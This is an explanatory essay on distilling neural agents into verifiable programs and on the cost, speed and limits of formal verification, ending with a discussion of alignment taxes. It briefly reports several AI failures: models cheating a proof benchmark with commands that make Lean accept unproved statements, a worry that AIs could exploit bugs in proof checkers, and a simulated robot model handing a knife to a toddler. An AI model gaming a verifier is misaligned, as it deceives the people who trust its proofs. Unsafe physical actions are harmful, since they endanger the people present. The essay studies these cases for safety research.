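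The first direct tests used simple games. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to imitate neural policies. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the network play several games, and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Give each situation a weight that reflects how much a bad action would cost there.
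3. Draw a sample of situations in proportion to their weights, and train a decision tree on it with CART, the greedy method that Breiman helped invent.
4. Let the tree play, record the situations it gets into, and look up what the network would have done in each.
5. Add these to the data and return to step 2. After many rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 4 gives the tree examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The weight in step 2 is

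weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then playing like the network. V(s) is the expected total if the network chooses the first action too. In a made-up example from Pong, a simple table tennis video game, the best and worst moves might lead to expected scores of 20 and 19.9 while the ball is far away, but 20 and 19 when it is about to pass the paddle. The second situation gets ten times the weight of the first. Weighting situations this way made the trees much smaller. To play Atari's version of Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points), while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

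Bastani and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of policy, the loss from copying grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the copy is accurate in the critical situations. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, so the evidence for those comes from the games:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the researchers verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (perfect) | 21 | How much the inputs can change without changing the move, in five situations |
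| Toy Pong, against a wall | 31 | 250 (perfect) | 250 | The player never loses, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 (perfect) | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, in a simplified model |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The trees matched the networks on three tasks and scored about 4% lower on the hardest.

The toy game shows what a proof can add. The tree had played perfectly in testing, but the verifier found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one question to the top of the tree, ran the verifier again, and proved that no losing cases remained. This took less than five seconds. The original network handled that case correctly, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others.

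They couldn't prove the same thing for Atari Pong because they had no formal description of how the game works. The tree also relied on other software to extract a few numbers from the screen images, such as the ball's position and speed, whereas the network had learned to play from the images themselves.

The larger trees are also hard to read. The 2024 paper *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a person can look up the rules that led a VIPER tree to one action, but can't do a deep tree's calculations themselves. A computer can still verify such a tree, and verification matters most for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal.

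### Short programs that drive

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, looked for readable programs that could drive a simulated racing car. They trained a neural driver, then searched for a short program that acted as much like it as possible. Like VIPER, the search compared the two in situations that the program itself got into, adding new ones as it went.

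The researchers supplied a template, in which if-then conditions choose between versions of a standard engineering formula. One program that the search found for the accelerator was

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of recent gaps) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − latest engine speed).

The program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. Its logic is easy to follow. It accelerates more when the engine speed is well below the target and eases off when the engine speed is already rising.

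But the program was slower than the neural network. On the easier of two tracks, the network took 54.3 seconds per lap and the program took 61.6, or 13% longer. On the harder track, the network took 109.7 seconds and the program took 158.9, or 45% longer.

The network was still essential for finding the program. Without a network to imitate, the search produced a driver that took more than two minutes per lap on the easier track, and found none that could finish the harder one. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro's view that the black box helps with learning, though here replacing it reduced performance. Rudin and colleagues suggest that performance may have dropped because copying a black box is a worse method than training a readable policy directly, or because no short set of rules drives as well as the network.

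The program finished all four unfamiliar tracks that the researchers tried, while the neural driver crashed on every one. But the program also drove more slowly and used fewer sensors, and a network with the same restrictions might have finished too, so the result doesn't show that networks in general adapt badly. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), which revisits this driving task and two others, argues that such tests are a poor measure of what programs can do in new situations.

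Verma and colleagues also proved some properties of their programs, for example that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration can't change by more than a set amount. This guarantee is much weaker than a proof that the car stays on the track.

### When a language model writes the player

In these early studies, people chose the form of the program and an algorithm filled in the details. A language model can write the whole program, using information about games and programming from its training data.

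Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 16 one-player text games. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, for a Python program that chooses every move. After each version played, the model received the program's score and examples of its illegal moves, and revised the code. This took about 89 rounds on average. The finished programs used only Python and standard libraries, without a language model.

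The table compares the average reward of the programs with that of two larger language models that chose each move themselves. The best possible reward is 1.

| Game | Program | GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg-jumping puzzle | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.682 |
| Fifteen puzzle (sliding tiles) | 0.597 | 0.183 | 0.103 |
| 2048 (merging numbered tiles) | 0.912 | 0.745 | 0.378 |
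| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 | 0.330 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 | 0.201 |
| Average of all 16 games | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.707 |

The programs won three games against GPT-5.2, lost five and tied eight, so their higher average comes from large wins in three puzzles. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times at this setting. The programs' cost advantage is clearer, since they cost almost nothing to run, while the experiments with GPT-5.2 cost about $640. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which might play these games better but might also write better programs.

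The Minesweeper program shows how such code can depend on unstated assumptions. It first works out which squares must be safe. If it finds none, it estimates each square's risk from the neighboring numbers. For squares with no neighboring numbers, it estimates the risk by assuming that the board has ten mines in total, which is common for an eight-by-eight board. If there were 20 mines, the program would underestimate the risk of those squares, whereas a person would read the new rules and adjust.

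Lou and colleagues didn't try pure programs on two-player games, which often require a player to think ahead about an opponent's replies. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, also at Google DeepMind, had a language model write the rules of the game as code instead of a strategy. Their method has four steps:

1. Give Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of the game and records of five games with random moves.
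2. Ask it for a *code world model*, a Python program that lists the legal moves, calculates what each move leads to, and decides when the game is over and who has won.
3. Test the program's predictions against the recorded games, and send any failures back to the model to fix.
4. Choose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a standard algorithm that plays out many possible continuations in the simulated game and concentrates on the most promising ones.

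Conventional software then makes every decision during play. It beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, including most of the four that the researchers invented so that the model could not have seen them. In the five games without hidden information, it did about as well as the same search using the game's real code.

These results show that a language model can write a program that plays better than the model itself, but not that code beats the best neural player. The search simulated 1,000 continuations before each move, and the opponent was a general-purpose language model. Lehrach and colleagues note that networks trained specially for a game can play strongly, but they didn't compare their programs with any.

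Even some familiar games were too complicated. Gin rummy has several stages of scoring, and after 500 calls to the language model, the code still got more than a fifth of its test predictions wrong. The code did well against Gemini only because Gemini played the game very badly.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the experiment with Connect Four. The world model with search beat the language model that wrote it 29 games to 1, and all the paper's experiments together cost about $2. But "verified" here means that the code predicted every sampled move correctly, not that anyone proved it correct, so such a model can still lose. For example, records of random chess games might contain few cases of castling, so a program with the wrong castling rule could pass every test and then plan badly against an opponent who castles.

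### A rule for Google's data centres

Outside games, one program of this kind helps run Google's data centres. Google's Borg scheduler decides which machines run which tasks, using a rule that gives each machine a priority. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly changes a program and an automatic test scores the results, found a new rule. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator built from records of past workloads, and Google then deployed the new rule across its whole fleet.

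*Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) reports that earlier neural schedulers had outperformed traditional methods, but that a significant gap remained before they could be used in practice. Its solution was to train an interpretable model on a neural scheduler's decisions. Code can be the better choice in a data centre even if a network would schedule slightly more efficiently, because the gain may not be worth the risk of a failure that engineers can't diagnose.

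This is the closest thing in everyday use to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because a neural network discovered the rule and ordinary code applies it. However, a good score in a simulator is not a proof, and the task is narrow. The rule only has to rank machines, and engineers can compare any two versions of it by replaying the same past workloads.

### What neural agents do now

Neural agents have meanwhile taken on much longer and more varied work. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures this by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes on 50% of attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

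Most of METR's tasks involve software. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while real work usually draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours.

Still, it is hard to see how a fixed program could compete on these tasks. Each task is different, so a program that could do them all would have to be able to write software. Alternatively, a network could write a new program for each task. That works well if the program then runs for years, as a scheduling rule might. But if the situation changes every hour, the network has to keep writing programs, which makes it the real agent. Developers could still check each program before it runs, but they would no longer be using the network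 only for learning.

Controlling a robot poses the same problem and also requires perception. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Some of its skill may have been in the saved code, but the test scored the model and code together.

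*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a post for the AI data company Toloka, compares GPT-6 Astra with a classical control system on a real two-armed robot. On a difficult object-selection task, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts when it controlled the robot directly from visual input, while the classical system succeeded in 30%. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on an easier task. Direct control was slow and cost about $5 per attempt. This is one company's experiment with one robot, and a better-engineered control system might have done better, but the network clearly outperformed the classical system in a direct comparison.

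These agents can be capable and still unsafe. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then in simulations where the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood its surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 out of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so such accidents would be rarer in ordinary use. The result is also relevant to the robotic surgeon, because it shows that even the same model can answer questions about a situation well and still act badly in it.

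### Which tasks suit a program?

Programs have done best when an automatic score could quickly distinguish good versions from bad ones. Lou and colleagues' model could try dozens of versions of a puzzle solver because the game scored each one. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an assistant gave wise advice or a surgeon reacted sensibly to an unusual injury.

Replacing a neural network with a program is also easier when a few meaningful numbers or symbols describe the situation, such as the position of a ball or the tiles on a board. Readable models have a similar advantage on tabular data. Verma and colleagues tested only inputs of this kind and left images for later work. If a robot needs a neural network to produce such a description from camera images, a proof about the program again does not cover the network.

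Stable rules also help, because a program that relies on there being ten mines or on a particular scoring system can fail when these change. But these advantages aren't always enough. Gin rummy has a clear score, a compact description and stable rules, yet the language model couldn't write its rules down correctly from the description and a few recorded games. The pattern also comes from only a few studies, in which researchers chose tasks they thought programs might manage.

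None of these studies compares a program without a neural network to a neural agent on more open-ended work, such as day-long software projects, open conversation or surgery. Lou and colleagues excluded nine games that players win by talking, such as Mafia, and Lehrach and colleagues left games with free-form text or images to future research. Programs might do better at these tasks than the current evidence suggests, but the success of readable models on vision benchmarks is no reason to expect it.

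A program can also restrict a network instead of replacing it, as in the previous section's chess example. In their main experiment, Lou and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash choose its own moves, while a program it had written rejected illegal ones and prompted it to try again. Illegal moves had caused 78% of Flash's losses in a chess competition. With the checking program, Flash won 56% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

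In separate tests on 145 games, the checking programs reached 100% accuracy on legal moves. But when the model played 16 one-player games with its checker, 0.1% to 3.4% of moves were illegal in seven of the games. A proof could rule out mistakes in the checker, because the rules of a game define exactly which moves are legal. A rule against handing knives to toddlers is harder to enforce this way, because the checker would first have to recognise the toddler and the knife.

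## What does proof add to the cost of software?

People who call verification expensive can mean three different things. To prove that a chess program's move checker never lets an illegal move through, for example, somebody has to write the proof. The verified program might also run more slowly than an ordinary one, and programmers may have to simplify the program, or leave parts of it out, before anyone can prove much about it. AI has made proofs far cheaper to write since 2025, and verified code often runs as fast as ordinary code, so the need to simplify is probably the most important of the three for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal.

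### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The usual example of an expensive proof is the one for seL4, a small operating system kernel that controls a computer's memory and decides which programs may communicate. Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA announced in 2009 that they had proved its C code correct. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

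Designing and writing the kernel took only about two person-years. Nine of the proof's 20 person-years went into tools and research that others could reuse. Klein's team expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take about six person-years, which is still nearly three times the work of designing and writing the kernel.

Much of the work goes into finding *invariants*, which are statements that stay true however long a program runs. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant is that after k steps the total equals the sum of the first k numbers. If that holds at the start and every step preserves it, the final total must be right. A kernel needs many invariants about memory and permissions, and every operation has to preserve all of them.

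### What the vericoding benchmark measured

The first section gave success rates from 2025 for AI systems that write both the code and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues built the tasks like this:

1. They collected problems from verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software.
2. Where a problem had no formal specification, a language model wrote one. The researchers deleted any existing solution and proof and left blanks in their place.
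3. A language model translated the specifications between Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Another check compared each translation with its source.

This produced 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the quality checks. A model then filled in the blanks. It succeeded if the verifier accepted the whole file and a separate script found no cheating, such as a command that makes Lean accept a statement without proof. On most tasks, the model had five attempts and received the error messages after each failure.

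| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus (Rust) | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

The rates Tegmark quotes in his 2025 talk pool nine models, counting a task as solved if any of them solves it. A developer can run all nine and keep the valid answer, because the verifier identifies it. On most benchmarks, pooled rates would be misleading, because nobody would know which of the nine answers to trust.

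An earlier section mentioned that the success rate for proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96%. Pooling exaggerates that rise, because the 68% came from one model in June 2024 and the 96% from several models together. The improvement is still large for single models, since the best one in 2025 reached 89%, cutting the failure rate from 32% to 11%.

Lean's low score is partly accidental. About a quarter of its tasks used a feature so new that the models' training data contained little of it. Together, the models solved only 7.6% of those tasks, compared with about a third of the rest.

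A more serious problem is that some of the successful proofs established the wrong thing. When the researchers inspected a small random sample of successes by hand, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In about a quarter of the sample, then, the AI had proved something other than what the original author wanted.

The tasks were also small, typically solvable in under 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often. The hardest group in Dafny was arithmetic on very long numbers, and the nine models together solved 48% of those tasks. This group includes the binary addition task from the first section.

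*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) still uses the benchmark as its main broad test and adds a second, in which the AI must complete or repair proofs inside an existing Lean project. But the clearest progress since 2025 has come from work on whole programs.

### 180 million lines in a few weeks

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many arbitrary inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many widely used libraries.

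A fuzz test can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic and Theorem therefore turned each test into a statement about all possible inputs in that range. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, an older proof system similar to Lean, checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library.

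The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is 900 times as many as seL4 needed. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, people would have taken 18,000 person-years to write them. The cost of writing proofs has clearly fallen sharply, though this comparison overstates the saving because a human expert would have looked for shorter proofs.

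However, "does not crash" is a weak property, since an image library that returned a blank picture for every photo would satisfy it. The proofs also assume that the program is single-threaded and runs on a model of a RISC-V processor, which is much less common than the processors in most laptops and phones. They don't cover programs that load other code while running, or faults in real hardware. Claude had to repair some of the libraries before the property held, and it couldn't prove it for every target it tried.

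The same project also proved a few stronger properties. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The description might have been wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases.

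Others soon proved properties of code for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues published *AlphaProof Code*, which proves properties of Signal's reference library in machine code for ARM processors. These properties include *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.

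A year earlier, Tegmark had said his own group was working on verifying Signal. The DeepMind proofs cover the library's cryptographic protocol, not the whole messaging app, but they establish much more than the absence of crashes, and they apply to code that people already use.

### Why nobody has to read the proof

Proofs of this length are useful only because a program, rather than a person, checks them. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. A prover with ten options at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences to search, but the checker goes through only the 50 steps it is given. It also doesn't matter if the AI often writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*).

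The most extreme example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, that Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, counts 175,187 files, two of which contain the whole claim. The key definition is a single line that requires every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, to have a real part of ½. Experts had already vetted this definition as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

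According to Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one checker accepted the 62-gigabyte exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 parallel threads, and an independently written checker took about 28 minutes on 80. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

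Checking a proof can take more computing than this. Another Lean project proved the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 10⁸, a huge finite calculation. Its library has 240 million lines, and theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mathstodon user, quotes its developers as saying that building it took more than 240,000 processor hours on a supercomputer. Building a library takes more work than checking an exported proof, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Still, a proof that relies on brute calculation can take a lot of computing to check, and a proof about a large table of learned numbers might be of this kind.

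The proof checker also has to be correct. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls that AI systems found a cluster of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers that year. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being asked. He responded by writing the faster of the two checkers that Sutherland timed, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

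### What people still have to trust

A claim to be proved about software usually takes longer to state than the Riemann hypothesis. Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That is only 0.4% of the total, but three times the length of seL4's source code. Later projects can reuse the part that describes how ARM processors behave.

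A mistake can also lie underneath everything that the proof covers. An AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data smaller than a gigabyte, at every compression level. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher describes fuzzing a verified zlib and finding a memory error in Lean's *runtime*, the ordinary, unproved code that every Lean program relies on. The equation also leaves out the purpose of the library, since a program that never made a file any smaller would satisfy it.

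This is why Keles (2026), though enthusiastic about verification, writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that hearing a system has been formally verified doesn't make him confident in it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling the software. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells that kind of work, but the benchmark's weak specifications support their claim.

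### Does verified code run more slowly?

Once a checker has accepted a proof, the computer can run the program without it, so a proof about existing machine code adds nothing to the running time. Chaudhuri and colleagues left Signal's code unmodified, so it runs exactly as fast as before. A verified program can be slower only if somebody wrote it differently in order to prove it.

That happened to some extent with CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France developed from 2005. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code requires. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself. In 2009, Leroy measured the speed of programs compiled with CompCert on a PowerPC processor. They ran about 7% slower than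 programs compiled with GCC, the standard free compiler, at its first level of optimisation, and about 12% slower than at its second. They ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised output.

CompCert's compiled code is a few percent slower because each optimisation needs its own proof, so the compiler uses fewer of them. But the proof worked as intended. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah used random programs to test compilers and found bugs in every compiler they tested, but six processor-years of testing found none in CompCert's verified optimiser.

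Most programmers still use GCC or LLVM, which are free, support more processors than CompCert and produce faster code. Some developers use CompCert for software in which a compiler bug could kill people. Airbus engineers studied it for flight control software. They had been turning optimisation off so that inspectors could match the machine code to the source, and CompCert produced faster code than that.

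In cryptography, verified code has spread much further. In 2017, Firefox adopted a verified version of Curve25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key. Mozilla reported that it was about 20% faster than the code it replaced. Google added verified arithmetic from a project called Fiat Cryptography to the library that Chrome uses. The project's developers found that the generated code was as fast as the best handwritten C, though hand-tuned assembly could still be faster. Apple has since published proofs for two newer algorithms in the cryptographic library on its 2.5 billion active devices, as Luca Reinhardt reports.

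Cryptography suits proof unusually well because the mathematics is in a published standard and a small mistake can expose everybody's keys. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that the code companies ship rarely looks like the algorithm in the standard, because programmers have rearranged it for speed. A proof can show that the two match. Browser makers could also swap in the new code without changing anything else, since it had to give exactly the same answers as the old code.

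Amazon's authorization engine is a larger example. About a billion times a second, it decides whether to allow a request to Amazon's cloud service. Over four years, a team rewrote the engine in Dafny, proved that the new code met a specification, and translated the code into Java. The specification had to match the old engine's behavior because customers relied on it, so the team compared the two engines on about 10¹⁵ real requests before the switch. Amazon deployed the new engine in 2024, and it was three times as fast as the old one.

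| Verified software | Compared with | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Programs compiled by CompCert (2009) | GCC, first and second optimisation levels | 7% and 12% slower |
| Curve25519 in Firefox | Firefox's previous code | about 20% faster |
| Fiat Cryptography | best hand-written C | about the same |
| Amazon's authorization engine | Amazon's previous engine | 3 times as fast |
| Signal's library | the same code without a proof | identical |

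The proof made bold changes to Amazon's code safer, because the verifier would reject an optimisation that broke the specification. But a careful rewrite without a proof might have been just as fast, so the proof can't take credit for the whole improvement. These examples are also all successes, and a verified program that turned out too slow might never have been published. They still show that verified code can compete on speed in demanding, everyday use.

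### What programmers leave out

The seL4 team made their proof feasible partly by limiting the kernel. They banned several features of C, such as calling a function through a stored address, and the original proof assumed a single processor core. More importantly, seL4 is a *microkernel*, which leaves file systems, network connections and most device drivers to other programs. Linux includes all of these and has tens of millions of lines of code.

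A developer who replaced Linux with seL4 would therefore need to find or write the parts that seL4 lacks, usually without proofs. seL4 suits people who need a small, trustworthy core. Engineers used it in an experimental unmanned helicopter for the US military, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has built it into its vehicle software. It has not displaced Linux on ordinary servers, although the proof doesn't slow the software down.

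AI may also reduce the need to simplify code for verification, if it can handle messy code. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries and DeepMind's about Signal concern code that programmers wrote without verification in mind. But both projects limited what they proved, Claude's to a single thread and DeepMind's to a protocol.

### Short specifications, written by people

In all these cases, people could agree on what the program should do. A compiler must preserve the behaviour of the source code, Curve25519 has a published definition, and Amazon's new engine had to make the same decisions as the old one. Chaudhuri and colleagues used 26,000 trusted lines, but cryptographers had already worked out what a secure messaging protocol should guarantee. Nobody has a comparable specification for recognising a face or giving good advice.

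None of these programs came from a trained network either, so their speed figures compare two programs that do the same job. Amazon tripled the speed of its engine without changing its decisions, but a program distilled from a large network might be fast, fully verified and much worse at the task than the network. The measurements of CompCert and Firefox can't be used to estimate how much capability distillation would lose.

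Some useful properties don't require anyone to specify the task, though. The no-crash property is the same for an image library as for a spreadsheet, and an AI could try to prove it for distilled code too. It could also try to prove that the code never opens a network connection or writes to a file outside its own folder. Such a proof would make the program safer to run even if nobody could define a correct answer.

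The length of distilled code may not prevent this. An earlier section estimated that the facts in a model with 8 billion parameters might fill 50 million lines of densely packed text. If all of that were ordinary code and needed 23 lines of proof per line, as seL4 did, the proof would be about 1.2 billion lines long, six to seven times as many as Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. Facts stored in a database would need far less proof, because one proof can cover every row. Code in which thousands of learned numbers affect every answer might need far more, but nobody has yet produced a large distilled program to test this.

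## Would a loss of capability stop developers from adopting distilled code?

If proofs take few resources to produce and verified code runs fast, the main remaining drawback of distilled code is the loss of whatever the network learned that the program doesn't include. A company that switched would be selling a less capable product, possibly while its rivals kept selling networks.

### What counts as an alignment tax

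Safety researchers call this kind of loss an *alignment tax*. The EA Forum's wiki entry defines it as the extra cost of making an AI aligned (roughly, making it try to do what people want) rather than leaving it unaligned. According to the blog post *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term.

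Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them agree to accept it together, and reducing it. Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) discusses two ways to reduce it: designing algorithms that are easier to align from the start, and transforming existing algorithms to make them aligned. Distilling a model into code would be a drastic transformation of this sort.

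In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divides the cost by where it falls:

- A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing the safer model needs to do equally well. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.
- A *development tax* is the money and effort that go into alignment. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop.
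- A *time-to-deployment tax* is delay. Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because the team could reuse its data and code.

Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar distinction between two kinds of competitiveness in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The paper calls a proposal *training competitive* if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, and *performance competitive* if the finished product can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. A distilled translator that took ten years to extract would not be training competitive, however good it was. Nor would a program extracted in a day be performance competitive if it could only add numbers.

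### Turning a compute penalty into a delay

A tenfold compute penalty sounds prohibitive, but AI is getting cheaper so fast that it can be restated as a wait. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a safer system costs ten times as much to run as an ordinary one, its cost will fall to today's ordinary price after

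delay in months = 12 × log(penalty) / log(yearly fall in cost).

For a penalty of 10 and a yearly fall of 13, this is 12 × 1/1.114, or about 11 months.

The yearly fall in prices is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall only 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The last row of the table assumes that the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over those two years and then stays there.

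| Yearly fall in cost | 10-fold penalty | 100-fold penalty | 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months | 32 months |
| 5-fold | 17 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | 7 months | 16 months | 32 months |

OpenAI's sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary ones, which would put them roughly two to three years behind at the 13-fold rate.

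This calculation holds only if the trend continues and the safer system benefits from it as much as ordinary models do. Sparse models are doubtful candidates for an equal benefit, because chipmakers design their hardware for dense ones. Benchmark scores also have to represent what customers want, and prices have to follow costs. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices.

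The safer system also stays 11 months behind for as long as the penalty lasts, because the ordinary systems keep improving while it catches up to today's price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A company 11 months behind would therefore be competing with models that anyone can download and run at home.

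Most of the computing for distilled code goes into finding the program and its proof, which happens only once. After that, the program may take almost no computing to run, like the game-playing programs that Gemini wrote. If it does everything the network did, its efficiency could even be an advantage.

The formula doesn't work if the program can't do everything. Leike's measure is the amount of extra computing needed to restore the lost performance, and for some losses no amount is enough. A program with the wrong scoring rules for gin rummy won't play better on a faster computer. Another wiki entry, LessWrong's *Alignment tax*, uses "Max Tax" for the extreme case, where aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. If nobody can distil a skill, the formula has no penalty to use, and falling prices will never make up for the loss.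 Better extraction methods might still recover the skill, but the price trend can't be used to predict when.

### Why developers might refuse

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Companies that buy access to a model over the internet can switch suppliers easily, so a supplier that is 10% more expensive could lose many of them in the long run. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike concedes that the products differed in other ways.

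Competition discourages switching more than the extra costs alone would, because each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose two companies each earn $50 billion a year from similar neural agents. If one switches to less capable code, its income falls to $20 billion and its rival's rises to $75 billion. If both switch, each earns $45 billion. Each company earns more by keeping its neural agents whatever the other does, so neither switches, even though switching together would reduce each company's income by only 10%.

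Even without rivals, a company would have reasons to hesitate. Leike notes that customers pay less for a weaker model, and that each day of delay loses revenue from people who would have bought the unaligned version.

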